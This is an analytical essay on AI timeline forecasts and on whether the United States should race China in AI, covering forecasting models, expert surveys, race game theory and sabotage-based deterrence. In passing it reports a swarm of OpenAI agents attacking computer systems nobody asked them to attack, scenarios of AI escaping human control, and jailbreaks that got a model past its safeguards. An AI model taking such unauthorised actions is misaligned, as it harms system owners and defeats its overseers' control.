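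Coding matters most at the beginning, and taste matters most once the company runs short of chips for experiments. If only taste kept improving after full automation, the group's median values in December 2025 imply that each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, so there would be no explosion. But in 38% of the runs, the doublings got shorter. A fast takeoff is also possible in the other runs, because the model includes new chips.

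The model leaves out any help AI gives chip-making or the wider economy, so the forecasters adjust its results by hand. Lifland, for example, raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from 43% to 60%. Until August 2026, the model also let each new method take effect without a training run, which made very fast takeoffs look too likely.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

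At first the group used METR's time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. This method requires guessing how long a horizon such an AI would need. For the group's original 2025 model, Lifland chose ten years and his co-forecaster chose six weeks. If horizons double every four months, that difference alone shifts the forecast by about 25 months. It is also unclear whether any finite horizon is the right threshold.

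Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue. They prefer the uplift method and give a simple version that requires only three numbers. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median values in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

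log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The next table changes one value at a time.

| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's values | 21 | May 2028 |
| Target uplift is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

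The forecast depends heavily on the present uplift and little on the target, which is the hardest of the three numbers to justify. The evidence on present uplift is poor. Kokotajlo drew a rough lower bound of 1.04 from METR's later study of programmers. The figure of 4 is the average from an April survey of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

The doubling time has the same weakness. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Correcting for the jump with Claude Mythos Preview gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

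The revenue method combines a fitted curve relating the leading company's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index with a guess at how much the company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score. Revenue figures are easy to obtain, but revenue also depends on prices, how many chips a company sets aside for customers, and how quickly customers adopt AI.

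Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had supplied the numbers, because someone who already expects an Automated Coder in about two years may unintentionally choose a horizon, an uplift and a revenue target that fit that date.

### Later, then earlier again

The table shows when Kokotajlo and Lifland thought each milestone was as likely as not to have arrived.

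| Date of forecast | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, Kokotajlo | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |

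Lifland's first entry is for a slightly stronger milestone, the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo's median had moved much further before then, from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

During 2025, the forecast dates moved later, mostly because the model changed. With Lifland's median values, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would help research less before it could do all the coding. The old model did not account for ideas tending to get harder to find, and a bug made it overstate AI's early help. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, the need for chips to run experiments added another, and new estimates of other inputs accounted for the rest.

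New evidence then pushed the dates earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that reduction moves his forecast earlier by only about six months.

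In August the forecasters still disagreed widely, even though they used the same model and had read the same evidence. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's figures that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's values, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All the authors now expect one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and their estimates of the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating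 AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

These dates come from several methods. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste linearly gives July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extrapolating the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. Another method uses the full model but keeps only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. The median of those runs was February 2027, three months later. The median moved later when the runs also had to show a speedup of only 1.2 in May.

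The February date deserves the least weight. If a model assigns a probability under 4% to something that then happens, the model may well be wrong, and the few runs that match what happened may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. The 2025 revision may have reduced AI's early contribution to research too much.

METR's estimate may also be too high. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3, AI's share would be about 1.2, which would hardly justify moving any forecast. The group was right to move its dates earlier, since Anthropic's internal scores also support earlier dates, but METR's heavily redacted report was the biggest reason for the change.

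### Can the data choose between the curves?

The best-known outside criticism concerns the original 2025 model. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, after going through the model's code. The main target was an assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take:

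T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The total never exceeds 10T, however large n becomes. The forecasters set T to 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, and the starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival of the superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

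titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data. They matched past horizons about equally well, but one became infinite by 2030 and the other reached only a few months. METR's chart had just 11 points at the time, far too few to settle the shape of a curve with several adjustable numbers. The model also failed when titotal ran it backwards. It implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster than in 2022 because of AI's help, whereas one of the forecasters had separately estimated AI's help at 3–30%. And a graph that the team had shared widely as its prediction didn't come from the model.

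Kokotajlo and Lifland conceded several errors, including the graph, and paid titotal $500, but they kept their main claim. They argued that a forecaster has to estimate important effects even where data are lacking, and that leaving out the possibility of accelerating horizons would also be a guess. They also argued that doublings should get easier at very long horizons. They called their model the least bad available and challenged critics to build a better one. Their updated version had medians of 2029 and 2030, though it still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

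titotal was right that the data couldn't support the curve. The reply is fair as a defence of making a forecast at all, but it means that the forecast rested mostly on the authors' judgement, which readers of a technical appendix full of graphs could easily miss. Progress since then has been fast, but that doesn't vindicate the curve, because many other curves would also have predicted fast progress.

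The newer model has some of the same weakness. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR's Thomas Kwa, found that the single input controlling whether doublings get easier could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built an alternative that has 8 adjustable inputs instead of 33 and does not use time horizons.

In Kwa's model, AI can do a fraction of research tasks and people spend all their time on the rest, so at 99% automation their work goes a hundred times as fast. The fraction rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa thought it was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. At the midpoints of his ranges, reaching 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. He assumed that effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI would reach 99% in late 2031. His simulations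 also account for AI speeding up research, ideas getting harder to find and growth in chips slowing, and their median date for reaching 99% is in 2032.

Kwa chose cautious assumptions: AI never does all the work, and neither horizons nor taste can take off by themselves. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people slow it down. That conclusion is too strong, because nobody has measured how automation rises with effective compute for tasks that lack a clear test of success. But his result suggests that titotal's objections affect whether automation comes in 2027 or 2032 more than whether it comes in the next ten years.

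### What a scenario can show

*AI 2027* is a story, and a story can be plausible at every step but very unlikely as a whole. If ten details each have an 80% chance of being right given the earlier ones, all ten will be right about 11% of the time. Lifland told Filan that the team chose what seemed most likely on the big questions, such as dates and government involvement, and then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. He thinks they gave the AI's particular goals only a 10% or 20% chance.

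The way *AI 2027* was written also tends to make its dates too early. According to its website, the team wrote the first period, then the one that seemed likely to follow, and so on to the end, before scrapping the draft and starting again. If a writer gives every stage its most likely length, the total will usually be too short, because a stage of technological development that will most likely take four months might take four years but can't take less than no time.

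The team said that 2027 was its most likely single year and that its medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as 80th-percentile fast, meaning there was perhaps a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly. In early 2026, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new median and so reported a much bigger delay than the forecasters had made.

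A scenario can't show how probable its events are, but writing one requires saying who does what and when. This exposes steps that a general argument skips and gives other people specific claims to check.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) carried out the first check in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared how far each measure had moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move, and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario's takeoff fills 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would run from month 32 to month 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029.

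The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, were predicted to reach 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. Time horizons were on schedule by the model's own curve, but grew at only 66% of the pace shown in the faulty graph. The average also depends on the weighting, and counting every prediction equally, instead of grouping similar ones, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

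AI's speed-up of research, the measure that matters most for takeoff, was furthest behind the predictions in *AI 2027*. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that it was at only 17% of what had been predicted, and that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. The main reason for the shortfall was that the *AI 2027* team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the scenario's starting point had been too high. The team replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's projections.

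By August the team put the overall pace at 70–90%. In November, after METR's assessment, it calculated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Within nine months, the measure that had lagged most had moved ahead. Some of that change is probably real, but it also shows how little anyone knew about this acceleration in February.

### Who answers, and what the question says

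Models like these reflect the views of a few people who think about AI full time. Surveys cover a wider group, many of whom have thought about the question much less. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. These estimates are 69 years apart, although the two milestones are nearly the same, since a machine that is better at every task could do every job. Respondents also gave different answers depending on whether they were asked for the chance of success by a given year or the year when that chance would reach a given level.

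The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly questions the same people, including 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events. The table shows LEAP's results alongside others.

| Who answered | Milestone | Median |
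|---|---|---|
| AI academics, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI academics, 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at most desk work | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at most desk work | 2047 |
| About 1,800 online forecasters, early 2026 | A general AI system, including robotic skills | August 2032 |
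| 421 followers of a project on AI, about the start of 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2030 |

The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The full wording is stricter than it appears in the table. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists also had to predict when most of the panel would agree that such an AI existed.

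The date of 2050 applies only if this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Together, the two answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by around 2057. By contrast, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts since August that development goes as fast as is technically possible. Different assumptions about regulation, war or a deliberate pause may therefore explain part of the gap between the two sets of forecasts.

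Questions about what a panel will agree on are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report and *Introducing LEAP* after critics objected to how it had handled a question that asked people to predict other panellists' answers. Critics also complained that the question offered only slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option to choose.

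Prediction markets and forecasting sites let anyone take part. On Metaculus, the source of the August 2032 figure, people submit probabilities without betting money, while Manifold users trade with play money. An aggregate of the two gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 in late 2025. These forecasts also depend on the question's wording. The newsletter *AGI Timelines* (2026) reported in February that the forecast for a "weakly general" AI, which needs no robotic skills, was about 2027. Forecasts can also change very fast. In 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the Metaculus date for the stronger system moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year.

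### The forecasters' record

Expert panels have mostly underestimated AI. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists on subjects from pandemics to AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%, close to Christiano's 8%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and specialists gave 24.6%. Both groups expected much more progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

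The LEAP panel made a similar mistake in 2026. In late April and early May, its experts forecast that the longest time horizon at 80% reliability would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert didn't expect a horizon of eight hours until 2030, but if the horizon doubled every four months from METR's May figure, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2026.

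AI's progress in mathematics also surprised the panel. In 2025, the median LEAP expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and about three-quarters of the experts saw at most a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. AI has already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

People who follow AI closely have done better on benchmarks. The 421 forecasters in the table came mainly from the social media followers and newsletter readers of AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, they predicted a score of 40% on a test of very hard mathematics, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for computer security was too low, at 62% when the result was 82%, and their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. But they expected the main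 AI companies to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most, and AI experts less so. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. Company leaders can see unreleased models, which helps them forecast, but they also benefit from getting investors excited.

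The panels' short-term record does not show who is right about 2030 or 2050. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to participants' views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later. Someone can forecast next year's scores correctly and still be wrong about how much those scores matter. The panels' record is a good reason to distrust their low forecasts for the next year or two, but it is much weaker evidence against their date of 2050.

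## The arguments for and against racing China

The American government has to choose its approach to China before anyone knows which forecasters are right. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI takes over research at the leading laboratories in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, but it will probably matter very little if AI doesn't outperform top professionals until 2050. Many people who want the United States to race have a date close to 2027 in mind, though some of their arguments don't depend on it.

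### What a lead could be worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his long essay *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage. He compares this advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly as many troops and tanks as the coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks while the coalition lost 31.

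Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists and engineers could produce a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a country would need a lead of two or three years to match the 20 to 30 year technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would equal 25 years of normal progress only if military technology advanced fifty times faster than usual.

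He does think months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because AI could go from roughly human-level to far better in that time. The leader might not need new factories or armies, since superhuman hackers could shut down a rival's forces. Hacking is the most plausible such shortcut, but defenders can use the same AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns of what the Chinese Communist Party could have done if it had had access to Claude Mythos Preview first, but it also reports that Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

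Aschenbrenner also expects that a country with superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, and tiny drones might disable them. Such an attack would have to be nearly perfect. If a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. Reducing that to 1% would require a 99.99% chance of destroying each launcher, in an attack that nobody has ever tried. A country could therefore be decades ahead in technology and still be unable to impose its will on a nuclear power.

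Another argument for racing is that an authoritarian state should not hold such an advantage. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup. Robots that obey one leader would remove that check, and AI could search every citizen's behaviour for disloyalty, so a dictatorship might become permanent. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, and doesn't claim that Americans have them. He wants to preserve the competition and experimentation that let societies correct their mistakes.

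This worry doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, because automated policing would strengthen a dictatorship even if AI improved slowly. But it supports preventing Chinese domination more than it supports American domination, because an American president with a perfectly obedient robot army would escape the same checks. An American lead also wouldn't stop the Chinese government from automating repression at home, because that probably doesn't require the world's best AI.

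Finally, a lead could give developers time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner expects that they may need to stop for perhaps six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they can control their systems. A country could do this and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. Once an American victory was certain, he would offer China a deal in which the United States shared the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promised not to interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would accept limits on the most dangerous technology.

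The plan relies on the American government to use its lead to improve safety. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls differ from the security response he expected. So his forecasts have been weakest on government action, which the plan depends on most.

The Trump administration's case for racing is broader and depends less on superintelligence. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, the White House argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI. It also supported research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but it did not present the American lead as a chance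 for developers to slow down.

In September 2026, several American AI executives called for slower development. President Trump called the idea a conspiracy that helps China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge (Reuters, cited in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). In UnHerd, Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. For Aschenbrenner, a lead loses much of its value if nobody will ever use it to slow down.

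### Amodei's attempt to have both

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had started that argument with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to improve much faster because it helps build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

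His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that everyone is complying.

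He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But he wants American companies to slow down only as much as their lead allows. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that if they slowed down more than that, Chinese projects would take the risks that American companies were avoiding. If those projects succeeded anyway, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

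To extend the American lead, Amodei asked Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

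Under this rule, American companies can slow down only until they use up their lead. If they are eight months ahead and Chinese companies keep their present pace, the Americans can work at half speed for 16 months before losing the lead, which delays dangerous AI by eight months. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, they would need a lead of the same length. In May 2026, Anthropic described the lead as at least several months and argued that tighter controls could increase it to between 12 and 24 months.

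The budget may last longer than this, because the speed of Chinese progress depends partly on the speed of American progress. Anthropic itself says Chinese laboratories have kept up partly by distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. If American companies released fewer new models, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. Amodei's rule doesn't account for this effect, though its size is uncertain.

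So far Anthropic has given up little of the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

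Chinese critics think Dario Amodei wants cooperation and containment at the same time. The two are logically compatible, since rivals have often armed themselves while negotiating. But the Chinese government has reason to suspect a trick when Anthropic calls for restraint while trying to cut off China's supply of chips. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with Chinese models. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about alignment. Shultz also rejects the claim that American companies are carefully preventing alignment failures, since OpenAI had just admitted to six more cases of worrying behaviour.

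Bauschard accepts that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, but sees an inconsistency in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control when he discusses safety, but assumes that the same AI would faithfully serve the Chinese state when he discusses China. Amodei could reply that these are two possible outcomes and both are bad. That is a reason not to let a careless rival win, but a much weaker reason to hurry, because hurrying makes loss of control more likely whoever wins.

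### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this trade-off between speed and safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

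A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the stronger one is ahead by Δ (delta). If the stronger team chooses safety s, the weaker team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. That gives the weaker team an expected value of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). The stronger team can therefore keep its lead as long as:

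s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

It will take as many precautions as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

These numbers have no real-world units, but the formula gives some support to both Aschenbrenner and his critics. A larger lead makes the winner safer, but so does less enmity, and halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead. A policy that widens the lead can therefore raise the chance of disaster if it also makes the rival more hostile. For example, if the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 67%.

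In a race, the weaker team is also the less careful one, because it has to give up more safety to stay close. To argue that democracies should lead, Anthropic cites American government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers may care less about safety, but some of the difference could come from being behind. In that case, if China took the lead from America, it might become more careful and America less so.

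*Racing to the Precipice* finds that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities, a result its abstract calls surprising. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have abilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either ability, both choose a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both abilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead, so teams that are nearly level take almost no precautions. The lead averages one-third, which raises the chance of disaster to 67%.

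This doesn't count against Amodei's embedded evaluators. In the model, the harm comes from knowledge of the teams' ability, whereas evaluators would mainly check their precautions. If each team could see that the other was being careful, and could punish it for cheating, the model would no longer describe their situation.

Extra teams also raise the danger. On the same assumptions, when nobody knows anyone's ability, each of n teams chooses a safety level of 1/n, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five.

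A two-year American lead over China would not give Anthropic or OpenAI two years to spend on safety, because each would still have the other right behind it. People who want a longer lead often overlook this. In late 2026 the two companies' best models were roughly level on Epoch AI's index. The companies are presumably less hostile to each other than the two governments are, but the lead between them is also smaller. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment warns that if even one major developer refuses to join an agreement, almost as much risk remains as with no agreement. Aschenbrenner proposes a government-led project as the solution, while Amodei proposes an agreement among companies, which the American government would have to permit and enforce.

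The model's assumption that the first powerful AI decides the whole race is roughly true in a very fast takeoff. In a gradual one, a company that is second in March may be first by June, so it has less reason to give up its precautions to win once. It would still face commercial pressure to release products quickly.

### When both sides expect to lose control

Armstrong and colleagues model teams that each choose how careful to be. In a simpler game, each country chooses only whether to race or hold back, and the outcome depends heavily on what both governments believe about the danger.

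Suppose the United States and China each get 80 points if both hold back. If one races alone and keeps control of its AI, it gets 100 points and the other gets 20. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 60. In any race, the developers might lose control, and then both countries get nothing. The table shows a country's expected points. The last column shows how likely the other country must be to hold back for holding back to be the better choice.

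| Chance of losing control | Race alone | Both race | Hold back while the other races | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 54 | 18 | Racing is always better |
| 30% | 70 | 42 | 14 | 74% |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 10 | 40% |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5% |

At 10%, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 54 points each, when they could have had 80 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a country that trusts its rival to hold back still does better by racing.

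When the chance of losing control passes 20%, racing alone is worth less than the 80 points a country gets if both hold back. A country that expects its rival to hold back then prefers to hold back too, but one that expects its rival to race still prefers to race. This makes the game a trust dilemma, and the countries can get stuck in a race that neither wants. As the danger grows, a country needs less confidence that its rival will hold back to justify holding back itself.

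Avoiding a race requires both sides to see the danger. If China puts the risk at 10%, it will race regardless, and an American government that puts the risk at 50% will then prefer to race too. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, described the same problem in September 2026, though he was writing about competing companies and the loss of his own profession. He wrote that if he stopped work, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

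Even a country whose rival is certain to race may do better by staying out. Suppose one racer has a 50% chance of losing control, but two racers cut so many corners that the chance rises to 90%. Joining the race is then worth 6 points and staying out 10. This is an extreme case, since with these payoffs staying out is better only if the risk from two racers exceeds 83%. It would also be hard to persuade any government to accept certain defeat for a better chance of survival.

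A gradual takeoff makes restraint easier to sustain. If a lone racer gets only 90 points and the country behind still gets 60, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of losing control exceeds 11%, rather than 20%. That chance may also be lower if developers can learn from smaller failures.

### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They say a government would run the enormous risks of a race to superintelligence only if it believed that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If that belief is true and the rival shares it, they argue, the race is self-defeating in three ways. The rival has a strong motive to attack before the other side wins, and both sides have a strong motive to neglect safety. If the United States wins, whoever controls the AI could have enough power to overturn American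 democracy. They conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma and should cooperate.

Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous", because each side will want to disable the other's data centres before they produce an unbeatable weapon. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were close to AGI. China might see a big American lead as a reason to act before it was too late.

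Aschenbrenner disagrees about the alternative. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a country would have gained little by secretly building a few hundred more. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could win the race by secretly breaking an agreement, so he calls the hope for a treaty fanciful.

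That is a serious objection, but it assumes the same fast takeoff that makes the race so dangerous. Someone who expects a fast takeoff has to choose between a race that may end in war or loss of control and an agreement that may collapse. The theory alone doesn't settle which is worse. In the game above, the answer depends on how confident each side is that the other will comply, which depends mostly on how well each can check the other's compliance.

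Katzke and Futerman are most convincing about a deliberate American crash programme, which could provoke a race that China would not otherwise have joined. They are less convincing if China is already going as fast as it can, because the United States then can't prevent a race by holding back, although it can still affect how close and hostile the race becomes.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one country tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. The three think this threat already exists, because data centres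 are large, fragile and hard to hide. They want governments to make deterrence more stable by agreeing on which actions would bring which response, and by building data centres away from cities. They also recommend keeping AI out of terrorists' hands and making more chips in the United States.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but that form of deterrence relies on a country retaliating after a nuclear attack it knows has happened. Under the newer proposal, a country must attack first, based on its judgement of what its rival's AI will become.

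Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that governments could see enough of a rival's progress to make this judgement, or that sabotage would stop a determined country. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show that researchers inside it have discovered a much better training method. Nobody has defined the point at which ordinary AI research turns into a bid for dominance, so a government could attack too early or too late.

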